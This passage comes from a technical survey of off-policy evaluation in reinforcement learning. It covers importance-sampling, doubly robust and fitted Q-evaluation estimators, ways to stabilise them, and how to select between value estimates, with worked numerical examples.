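$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i G_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the importance weights keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns, but makes it biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return the behaviour policy obtained. The bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

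Some analysts also cap the weights. In the example, capping the basic estimator's weights at 100 would lower its expected value from 10 to 0.98. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* caps the ratios in its main analysis and checks the result against an uncapped version.

Hospital records rarely include the probabilities with which clinicians chose their actions, so analysts have to estimate them. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) trains a model to imitate the clinicians and mixes in 5% uniformly random choice, which keeps the estimated probabilities away from zero. Errors in these probabilities multiply over an episode. If the model overstates the probability of every recorded action by 10%, the importance weight for a ten-step episode is too small by a factor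 of 2.6.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much of the log the weights leave in use:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is 1,000 for a thousand equal weights and 1 when only one weight is non-zero. If 10 of 100 records have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is about 33. For trajectory weights in a large log, it is roughly $n/\mathbb E[\rho^2]$, which is $n/2^H$ in the one-state example.

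Even moderate differences between policies greatly reduce the effective sample size over long episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares seven estimators on a simulated programme of family visits, with episodes of 4 to 64 steps. The largest importance ratio at any one step is 1.8, but the policies' action probabilities imply that the expected squared weight grows by at least 6% per step, so 500 episodes of 64 steps have an effective sample size of at most about 10.

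A high effective sample size can also be misleading, because the formula uses only the weights that appear in the log. Suppose one kind of episode makes up half of the target policy's episodes but only 1 in 10,000 of the behaviour policy's. Its weight is 5,000, and the weight of every other episode is about 0.5. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none of the rare kind. All the recorded weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, even though half of what the target policy does is missing from the log. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which is about 0.5 here when it should be close to 1.

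### Weighting states and actions instead

Marginalised importance sampling replaces the trajectory weight with the density ratio $w(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the data distribution:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,r\big].$$

In the clinic log with equal numbers of all four state-action pairs, only waiting with a stable patient earns a reward, and that pair has a ratio of 2. The weighted average reward is therefore $\tfrac14\cdot2\cdot1=0.5$, which gives the correct policy value of 1.

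In the one-state example, the density ratio is 2 for A and 0 for B, regardless of episode length. If the analyst knew the ratio, the estimate from 1,000 episodes would have a standard deviation of 0.17, almost as low as the direct method's.

But the analyst usually doesn't know it. Trajectory weights require only action probabilities, whereas the density ratio also depends on how often the target policy would reach each state. Estimation methods use a balance condition that follows from the definition of occupancy. For every function $f$,

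$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[f(s_0,\pi)\big].$$

An algorithm can search one class of functions for weights that satisfy this condition for every test function $f$ in a second class. If the second class contains the true Q-function, the condition holds for $f=Q^\pi$. By the Bellman equation, the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)-\gamma Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ at each state and action equals the average reward there. The left side of the condition is then the weighted average reward, and the right side is $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$. The estimate is therefore exact even if the weights differ from the true density ratio.

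The roles can also be reversed. Jiang and Xie describe a method that fits a Q-function $f$ and tests it with a class $\mathcal W$ of weight functions. If $\mathcal W$ contains the true density ratio, Bellman error telescoping gives

$$\big|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\Big|\mathbb E_\mu\big[w\,(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)\big]\Big|.$$

Minimising the right-hand side over $f$ controls the error without Bellman completeness, but the analyst has to assume that one class contains the Q-function, that the other contains the density ratio, and that the ratio is finite. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Foster and colleagues, who assumed a class containing the Q-function but not one containing the density ratio. Training is harder than for FQE because one function is trained to minimise the same objective that the other is trained to maximise. Jiang and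 Xie warn that such problems can be difficult to tune with neural networks.

### The doubly robust estimator

For a single decision, the doubly robust estimator of Dudík and colleagues takes the predicted reward of the target policy and adds $\rho\,(r-\hat R(s,a))$, the weighted error of the prediction for the recorded action. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to sequences by treating each step as a single decision whose reward includes the estimate for the rest of the episode:

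$$\hat V_t=\hat Q(s_t,\pi)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the action ratio at step $t$, and $\hat V_H=0$ after the last step. Substituting each step into the one before gives

$$\hat V_0=\hat Q(s_0,\pi)+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\big[r_t+\gamma\hat Q(s_{t+1},\pi)-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$ and the value after the last step is zero. The first term is the direct estimate. The brackets contain the TD errors along the recorded episode.

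With correct weights, the weighted TD errors have the same expected value as under the target policy. Because Bellman errors telescope, the expected value of their discounted sum is $J(\pi)-J_{\hat Q}(\pi)$, the gap between the true value and the direct estimate. Adding this sum therefore removes the bias of any $\hat Q$. If $\hat Q$ is the true Q-function, the TD errors have mean zero given any state and action, so wrong weights don't cause bias. The method is called doubly robust because either correct weights or a correct $\hat Q$ is enough to remove the bias.

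*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines a value function with an estimated density ratio instead. In the notation used here, with an estimated ratio $\hat w$ and unlimited data, the error of such an estimator is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(w-\hat w)\,(\hat Q-\mathcal T^\pi\hat Q)\big].$$

It is zero if either estimate is correct, and small if both are nearly correct. Miyaguchi's formula for the error of linear FQE has the same form, with the best linear fit to the density ratio in place of $\hat w$.

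The unbiasedness argument also holds only if $\hat Q$ is fitted to different records from those used to compute the correction. In the clinic log where 45 of 100 treated patients recovered by chance, the FQE table converges to an estimate of 0.97. The TD errors on those same records average exactly zero for every state-action pair, so a density-ratio correction would leave the estimate unchanged. Jiang and Li recommend splitting the log into parts, correcting each part with a Q-function fitted to the others, and averaging the results.

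### When the correction does harm

Jiang and Li trace the doubly robust estimator's variance to the randomness of actions, rewards and transitions. A better Q-function reduces only the part due to actions. Even with a perfect Q-function, the squared weights amplify the other two parts. The one-state example shows the size of this effect with 1,000 episodes.

| Estimator | Standard deviation (true value 10) |
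|---|---|
| Trajectory importance sampling | 10.6 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.8 |
| Doubly robust, perfect Q-function | 1.4 |
| Marginalised importance sampling, known density ratio | 0.17 |
| Direct method | 0.14 |

Jiang and Li also prove that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q-function if the analyst assumes nothing about the problem's structure and so treats every distinct history as its own state. The last two methods in the table have lower variance because they pool data from all visits to the same state.

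Errors in both the weights and the Q-function can make the corrected estimate worse than the direct one. Suppose a Q-function overestimates the policy value by 0.2 because of an error at the first step. If the weights there are 10% too large, the correction subtracts 0.22 and leaves an error of −0.02. If the same error arises at the tenth step and all ten ratios are 10% too large, their product is about 2.6 times its correct value, so the correction subtracts 0.52 and leaves an error of −0.32.

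In theory, a diverged Q-function does not bias the doubly robust estimator, but whether the correction works depends on the weights. The earlier two-state example with zero rewards has only one action, so every weight is 1. After 100 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$, FQE's estimate for state 1 was about 2,200 instead of 0. When the TD errors along a recorded episode are added to this estimate, they cancel all of it except the discounted value estimate for the final state. After 100 steps, the remaining error is only 0.12.

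Now suppose FQE has diverged in the one-state example and assigns a value of one million to the target's action at every step. The doubly robust estimate equals the per-decision estimate plus

$$1{,}000{,}000\times(1-\text{average trajectory weight}).$$

If the log contains no matching episode, the error is about a million. With one match it is about −24,000, and with two it is about −1,048,000. The estimator is still unbiased, but its standard deviation is about a million.

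*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduces two estimators. The first, weighted doubly robust, extends the doubly robust estimator by dividing the weights at each step by their average. This would cancel the error of one million if there is at least one match, because the error is the same at every step. It would not generally cancel errors that differ between states. The second, MAGIC, blends in model-based estimates by using weighted corrections for the first few steps and fitted values for the rest. It computes this for several switching points and chooses the combination with the lowest estimated mean squared error.

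### Comparisons between the families

In the broadest comparison among these sources, Voloshin and colleagues (2019, final version 2021) tested 33 methods in eight environments, including small graphs, grid worlds, a car that must climb a hill, and the Atari driving game Enduro. They varied the episode length, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment, the difference between the policies, and how well the function class could represent the values.

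No family of estimators was the most accurate in every experiment. MAGIC with FQE came within 10% of the lowest mean squared error in 30.0% of the experiments, compared with 23.7% for FQE alone, 19.0% for a 2018 density-ratio method, and 12.9% for FQE with the standard doubly robust correction. None of the four trajectory-weighting variants did so in more than 6.4%.

Voloshin and colleagues also reported this percentage for each set of conditions. In the table below, all three combined estimators use FQE's Q-function, and the last column shows the best trajectory-weighting variant. The first five rows use lookup tables that can represent the true values.

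| Conditions | FQE | Doubly robust | Weighted doubly robust | MAGIC | Density ratio | Trajectory weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes, similar policies | 41% | 23% | 22% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| Short episodes, different policies | 36% | 14% | 17% | 38% | 30% | 2% |
| Long episodes, similar policies | 50% | 22% | 24% | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| Long episodes, different policies, no randomness | 16% | 18% | 30% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
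| Long episodes, different policies, randomness | 31% | 2% | 0% | 25% | 42% | 25% |
| Function class too simple | 0% | 6% | 14% | 25% | 7% | 14% |
| Flexible class, behaviour policy poorly estimated | 0% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| Flexible class, behaviour policy well estimated | 8% | 8% | 25% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The combined estimators helped most when the function class was too simple, which causes the bias they are designed to remove. The standard and weighted doubly robust estimators did very badly when episodes were long, the policies differed and there was randomness, as expected from Jiang and Li's variance analysis. Trajectory weighting's 25% in that row may not mean it was accurate. An estimate of zero has a relative squared error of 1, which ranks near the top if most other methods do worse.

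Voloshin and colleagues also found that a large difference between the target and behaviour policies can increase FQE's error more than long episodes, which are commonly believed to be the main problem. They changed a ten-step baseline in two separate ways, each of which raised the largest possible trajectory weight to about 3.5 billion. Extending the episodes to 100 steps raised FQE's relative mean squared error from 0.0018 to 0.06. Keeping ten steps but making the target policy much more different from the behaviour policy raised it to 0.66. In Enduro, with 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the recorded returns.

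More recent studies tend to apply a few estimators to one problem. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) used FQE and weighted importance sampling with capped ratios to evaluate four policies for retrieving the documents needed to decide whether an insurer should approve a treatment.

| Training method | Weighted importance sampling | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | −0.012 | −0.34 |
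| Implicit Q-learning | −0.021 | −0.17 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.055 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of the recorded actions | −0.084 | −2.41 |

Both estimators separate the top two policies from the bottom two, but they disagree about which is best. The FQE figures are 8 to 40 times as large as the other estimator's. If both columns estimate the same policy value, at least one of them is badly wrong.

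### What agreement and disagreement show

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports four estimates to "triangulate" the policy value: simulation in a fitted model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimation. The weighted doubly robust estimate reuses FQE's values, and all four estimates come from the same patients, so they are not independent.

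Estimators can therefore agree because they share a gap in the data. In the clinic log with no treated unstable patients, the network valued treating them at 2, and FQE's estimate was 2 instead of 1. The doubly robust correction is zero, because the target policy never does what the clinicians did with unstable patients and the TD errors for stable patients are zero. Weighted importance sampling drops the unstable patients and, given enough data, averages the remaining returns to about 2. All three estimates therefore agree at about twice the true value. Basic importance sampling gives about 0.5, and the average trajectory weight is about 0.25 instead of 1, which is a sign that coverage is missing.

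The estimators can also share a bias from information missing from the records. Voloshin and colleagues note that human decision-makers may act on things they don't write down. If clinicians mostly treated the unstable patients who already looked likely to recover, the log would make treatment look too effective. FQE would reproduce the inflated recovery rate, and importance weights based on the recorded state would not correct it.

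Disagreement between FQE and a doubly robust estimate is more informative when the importance weights are reliable. Suppose FQE's estimate is 10 and the average doubly robust correction is −4. If the action probabilities are known, the log covers all the target policy's actions, and the correction has a standard error of 0.5, the Q-function is almost certainly biased. If the standard error is instead 10, as can easily happen when the effective sample size is close to 1, a correction of −4 is no evidence against FQE.

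## Which changes to training make the estimate more stable?

Some changes to FQE remove a cause of divergence, while others only slow it down or limit how large the estimates can get.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy weighting | The regression undoes the Bellman update | A density ratio to estimate | Policy evaluation, with linear models |
| Layer normalisation | Self-excitation | Different extrapolation | Policy learning |
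| Slower target network | Fast feedback from predictions to targets | Many more training steps | Policy learning |
| Penalty on large parameters | Growing parameters | Bias | Both |
| Compressed targets | Targets of very different sizes | Bias when outcomes are random | Policy learning with new data |
| Clipping | Impossible values | Can hide divergence | Policy learning with new data, not separately |
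| Residual minimisation | Errors that grow from round to round | A second function class | Theory only |

The two-state example shows how several of these changes work. We use the version with equal data for both states, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of −0.8 and 0.2. The estimates are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, the true values are 1 and 2, and each round of ordinary FQE multiplies the error by 1.08.

### Weighting the regression by occupancy

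*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* leaves FQE's targets alone and only gives each squared error a weight:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(s_i,a_i)\,\big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma Q_{k-1}(s_i',\pi)\big)^2 .$$

Each weight estimates the ratio $w_\beta=d_\beta/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the data distribution and $d_\beta$ is the target policy's occupancy under a discount factor $\beta$ that may differ from $\gamma$. In the main version, the policy starts from states drawn from the log instead of the real initial states. The analyst estimates the weights once and reuses them in every round, with any regression method that accepts weights.

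As in the earlier argument for $\beta=\gamma$, moving one step forward can raise a mean square under $d_\beta$ by at most a factor of $1/\beta$. For the difference $g$ between two candidate functions, this gives

$$\mathbb E_{d_\beta}\big[(\gamma\,\mathbb E[g(s',\pi)\mid s,a])^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{d_\beta}\big[g(s,a)^2\big].$$

The Bellman update therefore multiplies root-mean-square distances under $d_\beta$ by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 whenever $\beta>\gamma^2$. The weighted regression is a projection under the same distribution, so it cannot increase these distances if the function class is closed and convex. Under these conditions, the two steps together are a contraction even without Bellman completeness, when the regression may not fit the targets exactly.

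If the class contains the true Q-function, the iteration converges to it. Otherwise, it converges to a function whose error is at most $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times that of the best function in the class, which is about 19 times when $\beta=\gamma=0.9$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 lowers the contraction factor from 0.95 to 0.90, but the weights can then vary more.

In the two-state example with $\beta=0.9$, half the starts are in state 1, and the process leaves it after one step. Its occupancy is $0.1\cdot0.5=0.05$, and that of state 2 is 0.95. Dividing by the data share of 0.5 gives weights of 0.1 and 1.9. The regression now behaves as if 5% of the data came from state 1, so the factor per round is

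$$0.9\cdot\frac{4-2\cdot0.05}{4-3\cdot0.05}\approx0.91 .$$

The error shrinks by 9% a round instead of growing by 8%, and the estimates converge to 1 and 2.

The choice of starting states matters when the class does not contain the true Q-function. In the earlier example with only constant functions, the true values were 9 and 10, and ordinary FQE converged to 5. Weights of 0.1 and 1.9 give 9.5, which is the correct average if patients are equally likely to start in either state. If all patients start in state 1, the policy value is 9, and the weights computed from that start (0.2 and 1.8) give 9. The paper proves more generally that with exact weights from the real initial states, $\beta=\gamma$, and a class that allows adding a constant to any function, the estimated policy value is correct even if the estimated Q-function is not.

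### Estimating the weights

An analyst has to estimate the weights from the log. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) does this with a second loop called FORE, which starts with equal weights. Each round moves the weighted records one step forward under the target policy, mixes them with fresh starts in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and fits new weights that make the log match this mixture. In the two-state example, one round is enough. Moving forward puts everything in state 2, and mixing in 10% fresh starts gives the correct occupancies of 0.05 for state 1 and 0.95 for state 2.

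With many states, each round fits a function $h$ and uses weights proportional to $e^h$. Write $x_i$ for a recorded state-action pair, $x_i^+$ for the next state with an action from the target policy, $x_j^0$ for one of $m$ starting pairs, and $\omega_i$ for the current weights. The new $h$ minimises

$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h(x_i)}\Big)-(1-\beta)\,\frac1m\sum_j h(x_j^0)-\beta\,\frac{\sum_i\omega_i\,h(x_i^+)}{\sum_i\omega_i}.$$

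The first term lowers $h$ across the logged data, and the other two raise it where the target policy starts and where it goes next. The loss does not use rewards.

FORE avoids FQE's conflict between two measures of distance by relying on the same one for its update and its fit. The update moves the distribution forward and mixes in fresh starts, which shrinks its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the true occupancy by a factor of $\beta$. Because the fit uses the same divergence, the class of weights only has to contain the true ratio. Minimax methods for estimating the ratio usually also need a class of test functions rich enough to detect the error in every candidate.

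Together, the two loops need one class that contains the true Q-function and another that contains the true density ratio, plus good coverage. The guarantees also require several other conditions:

- The density ratio must be bounded, so the log has to cover everything the target policy does.
- The class of Q-functions must be closed and convex, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width. The class of functions $h$ must be convex too.
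- The recorded transitions must be independent, and the analyst must estimate the weights on different data from those used for FQE.
- The true ratio must be positive wherever there are data. A deterministic target policy violates this if the log contains other actions, so the analyst would first have to drop those records.

The bound contains the product of the error in the weights and the error the regression introduces when fitting the Bellman targets, so this term is zero if the weights are exact or the function class is Bellman-complete. Ordinary FQE is equivalent to setting every weight to 1, and the resulting weight error does not shrink as the log grows.

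FQE is guaranteed to converge at $\beta=\gamma$ if every weight is within a fraction $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ of its true value. This allows errors of up to 5% at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 0.5% at $\gamma=0.99$. The real tolerance can be much larger. In the two-state example, FQE would still converge if the weight on state 1 were six times too large and the weights averaged 1.

If a few weights are extreme, the analyst can raise all of them to a power below 1 and rescale them. In the example, taking square roots of the weights gives a factor of 0.95, which is still below 1.

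For logs with missing state-action pairs, van der Laan and Kallus propose a version that stops counting rewards when the target policy first reaches an uncovered pair. In the clinic log with no treated unstable patients, three quarters of patients reach one immediately. The quarter who start stable contribute $0.25\cdot2=0.5$ to the policy value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the uncovered 75% of the occupancy could add anything from 0 to $0.75/0.5=1.5$. The policy value must therefore be between 0.5 and 2. The true value is 1, while FQE's estimate was 2, the top of the range.

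### How much weighting helped in tests

The tests on Baird's example and on random decision processes used exact weights, which only a simulation can provide. In Baird's example, the target policy always took an action leading to one central state, while the behaviour policy took it less and less often. The random processes had 100 states, four actions and five possible next states per action. The model had five features and could represent the true Q-function, but was not Bellman-complete. Weighting kept FQE stable in both settings, whereas the unweighted version slowed down or diverged.

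A third test estimated the weights with FORE. The task was to balance a pole on a simulated cart, which restarted after each failure so that the process never ended. The behaviour and target policies used the same control rule with different amounts of randomness, and both discount factors were 0.98. Across 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each, weighting reduced the mean absolute error from 6.000 to 5.148 and improved the estimate on 44 of the 50. The 95% interval for the average improvement was 0.61 to 1.09.

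The gain was consistent, but 86% of the error remained. Rewards lay between 0 and 3, so returns could range from 0 to 150. The test was also fairly easy, since the median effective sample size was 76% of the log. Both versions used 64 random features and solved directly for the point where FQE would settle. The experiment shows that weighting made that point more accurate, but it didn't test whether estimated weights stop a neural network from diverging.

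### Layer normalisation and slower targets

Layer normalisation rescales the activations within each layer to a standard mean and spread for every input. This addresses self-excitation because a gradient step on a record then has its greatest effect at that record and less effect on inputs farther away.

Yue and colleagues compared layer normalisation with other techniques on a simulated walking robot, using a policy learner without a slow target network. Layer normalisation kept both the Q-values and the SEEM, their eigenvalue measure of self-excitation, under control. Normalising the weights instead of the activations also reduced divergence. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, and dropout, which randomly switches off units, did little better than no remedy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch, made the Q-values oscillate,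 possibly because it uses the same averages for recorded actions and the policy's actions, which have different distributions.

Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual transitions, it raised conservative Q-learning's total score on nine tasks from 50 to 300, but with the full datasets, scores barely changed. These are scores of learned policies, so they don't show how accurate value estimates for a fixed policy would be. Normalisation also adds no information about actions missing from the log.

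Updating the target network more slowly slows the feedback. If the target network moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way to the current network at each step, and the current network always fits its targets perfectly, then the error in the two-state example grows by a factor of $1+0.08\tau$ per step. At $\tau=0.001$, it takes about 8,700 steps to double. The estimate still diverges, but the error grows by only 8% over 1,000 steps, which could be mistaken for mild drift.

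Slower updates also delay correct estimates. For a state that always leads back to itself, the remaining error shrinks by a fraction $\tau(1-\gamma)$ per step. At $\tau=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate has moved only 63% of the way to the true value after 100,000 steps.

### Penalties, compressed targets and clipping

A penalty on large parameters can stop divergence and still produce a badly wrong estimate. If the analyst adds $\lambda\theta^2$ to the sum of squared errors in the two-state example, each round becomes

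$$\theta_k=\frac{5.4\,\theta_{k-1}-0.4}{5+\lambda}.$$

Any penalty $\lambda$ above 0.4 makes this example converge. At $\lambda=0.5$ the factor per round is 0.98 and the curve is smooth, but the estimates settle at −4 and −8 instead of 1 and 2. Stronger penalties move the estimates closer to zero but never make them positive. The model could represent the true values exactly, so the penalty causes all the error.

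Compressed targets help when values differ greatly in size. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, train two FQE networks on the transformed target

$$\text{symlog}(x)=\text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

and convert the predictions back afterwards. A target of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so networks with very different value scales can share one learning rate.

The drawback is that averaging the logarithms of returns and converting back does not give the average return. Suppose a treatment leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. Ordinary regression predicts 50, but regression on compressed targets predicts $\sqrt{101}-1\approx9$ after converting back. In the clinic example, where outcomes vary much less, the value of treating an unstable patient would converge to 0.62 instead of 0.67, and the policy value to 0.96 instead of 1.

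Goodall and colleagues use FQE inside an algorithm that keeps collecting new data. Turning off the compression lowered the learned policies' returns on every robot task they tried, but they did not measure how accurate the value estimates were. An analyst with a fixed log also cannot count on new data to correct mistakes.

In some experiments, Goodall and colleagues also clipped predictions and targets at $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward as estimated during training. No policy can have a higher value than this if the estimate is correct. They combined clipping with slow target networks, layer normalisation and a final layer initialised to zero, but did not test these separately.

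Clipping can make a diverging estimate look like a converged one. In the two-state example, the feasible range is from $-0.8/0.1=-8$ to $0.2/0.1=2$. The estimates start at zero and fall until state 2 reaches −8 after about 20 rounds. Clipping then fixes the targets at −8 for state 1 and −7 for state 2, and the next regression gives $\theta=-4.4$. After that, the estimates stay at −4.4 for state 1 and −8 for state 2, although the true values are 1 and 2. An analyst can detect this by recording how often clipping changes a target and by repeating the run without clipping.

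The feasible range is also often too wide to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, it runs from 0 to 100. If the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end of an episode, as in the sepsis simulator, the analyst can use the much narrower range from −1 to 1.

### Minimising the Bellman error instead of iterating

FQE's errors can grow because each regression uses the previous one's output. Bellman residual minimisation avoids this by searching for a single function with a small mean squared Bellman error. In the two-state example this error is $0.34\,(\theta-1)^2$, which is smallest at the correct value, $\theta=1$.

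Residual minimisation can also give a much better answer than FQE when the function class is slightly wrong. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.01 and 0 and 33% of the data from state 1, the true values are 0.01 and 0. FQE converged to 0.825 and 1.65, while residual minimisation gives −0.011 and −0.022.

Those transitions are deterministic. When next states are random, the squared TD error also contains the variance of the next state's value, which is known as the double-sampling problem. An auxiliary function $\zeta$ can estimate this variance so that the method can subtract it:

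$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]=\mathbb E_\mu[\delta^2]-\gamma^2\min_\zeta\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f(s',\pi)-\zeta(s,a))^2\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error of $f$. The best $\zeta$ predicts the average next-state value from the current state and action. The overall problem is a contest between two functions. Training adjusts $f$ to lower the objective and $\zeta$ to raise it.

The auxiliary class must be able to represent the average next-state value for every candidate $f$. If it cannot, the method subtracts too much and bad candidates look better than they are. In the extreme case where $\zeta$ can only be zero, the objective in the two-state example is $0.34(\theta-1)^2-3.24\,\theta^2$, which has no minimum, so the estimate diverges. If the class is so flexible that $\zeta$ fits each record's next-state value exactly, the method subtracts nothing and the variance stays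 in the objective.

This requirement resembles Bellman completeness, since the average next-state value is the part of the Bellman update that depends on random transitions. But the auxiliary class can be larger than the class of Q-functions, so the analyst can enlarge it without adding Q-functions whose updates it must also represent.

*Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (Kang and Jang, 2025) analyses how well gradient training solves this problem. After $T$ steps on $n$ independent records, the excess error falls in proportion to $1/n+1/T$, under conditions on the curvature of the objective. The result covers policy learning with a bonus for random actions, not the evaluation of a fixed policy. It also bounds the Bellman error, and turning that into a bound on the policy value requires good data coverage.

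Minimax estimators also use a second class, but multiply the Bellman error by test functions instead of squaring it. A test class that contains the true density ratio can be enough to get the policy value right, as in the method Jiang and Xie describe. Guarantees for the whole Q-function typically require the stronger condition that the test class contain the Bellman error $\mathcal T^\pi f-f$ of every candidate $f$, up to scaling.

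### When to stop

Any of these methods can give a different estimate if the analyst stops training at a different point. Suppose the true value is 100, the discount factor is 0.99 and FQE starts from zero. The estimate passes 40 after 51 rounds and 80 after 161. An analyst who stops when the result looks plausible will therefore report roughly the value they expected, whether that was 40 or 80.

Stopping when the curve flattens is less arbitrary but still risky. In this example, the remaining error is 99 times the most recent change, so a rule that stops when the estimate moves by less than 0.1 per round leaves an error of almost 10. For exact updates on a table, the largest remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the last round, so at $\gamma=0.99$ that change must be below about 0.01 to guarantee an error below 1. Neural networks have no such guarantee,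 and both the penalty and clipping examples above would pass any flatness test.

A safer approach is to set the number of rounds in advance from the discount factor. Reducing the starting error to 1% at $\gamma=0.9$ takes 44 rounds with a table and 88 by the guarantee for occupancy-weighted FQE with $\beta=\gamma$. For FORE, van der Laan and Kallus show that

$$K\ge\frac{\log n}{\log\big(2/(1+\gamma)\big)}$$

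rounds make the effect of the starting weights negligible. With 25,000 records and $\gamma=0.98$, that is about 1,008 rounds. The analyst can also decide beforehand to average the last few checkpoints. This reduces jitter, but not bias.

A warning sign that doesn't depend on the estimate is a better reason to reject a run. Yue and colleagues' Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM) is computed from the network's gradients, regardless of whether the value is plausible. But a positive SEEM may be a false alarm when the target network updates slowly.

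The same circularity arises if the analyst adjusts the penalty, the clipping range or the target network's update speed until the estimate looks right. Wang and colleagues avoided it in their 2021 experiments only because they could measure the true error for each penalty in a simulator.

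## Can held-out data show which value estimate to trust?

Anyone who runs FQE must choose a network architecture, a learning rate, a penalty and a number of rounds, and these choices can change the result completely. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, used FQE to pick control policies for a simulated bicycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three policies with the highest estimates averaged 0.88 with one random-forest setting and 0.24 with another. In a simulated mobile-health problem, the same average was 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with a strong one.

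In supervised learning, the analyst would fit every version and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out records. With FQE, that loss can rise as the value estimate improves. Suppose state s leads to A or B with equal probability. Both end the episode, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. There is only one action and no discounting. Half the records come from s and a quarter each from A and B. The true values of s, A and B are 0.5, 1 and 0.

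Starting from zero, FQE's first round fits the rewards and gives (0, 1, 0). Its targets contain no randomness, so the held-out loss is zero. The second round gives the correct values, but its held-out loss rises to 0.125 because the targets for s are now 1 or 0 at random while the prediction is 0.5. An analyst who chose the round with the lowest held-out loss would report a value of 0 for s instead of the correct 0.5.

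### The double-sampling problem

The two rounds had different targets, so their losses were never comparable. An obvious repair is to ignore how each Q-function was trained and compute its TD error on held-out records, using its own values at the next state. This score can still favour wrong values:

| Values of s, A and B | Mean squared TD error | Mean squared Bellman error | Variance of the targets |
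|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (true) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.03375 | 0.03125 |

Both wrong candidates score lower than the true values, and the last one also has the wrong value for s. No set of values scores below 0.0625, so an analyst with unlimited data and every possible candidate would choose the second row.

Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write out the reason. With $\delta_Q=Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',\pi)$ for the TD error (the sign convention in this section),

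$$\mathbb E_\mu[\delta_Q^2]=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(Q-\mathcal T^\pi Q)^2\big]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\gamma Q(s',\pi)\mid s,a)\big].$$

The variance term depends on the candidate. Moving the values of A and B closer together makes the targets for s less variable, which lowers the score even though it makes the values wrong. More held-out data would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the same score more precise.

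Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the variance term, because the expected product of their TD errors is the squared Bellman error. For the true values, each error at s is independently +0.5 or −0.5, so the product averages zero. Researchers call the need for this second sample the double-sampling problem. A log with continuous measurements almost never contains the same state twice.

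In a deterministic environment with a deterministic target policy, the variance term is zero and the squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error.

### Is the true Bellman error a good score?

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, argue that even the exact Bellman error is a poor substitute for the error in the values. If $\Delta$ is the value error, the Bellman error at a state and action is

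$$\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Delta(s',\pi)].$$

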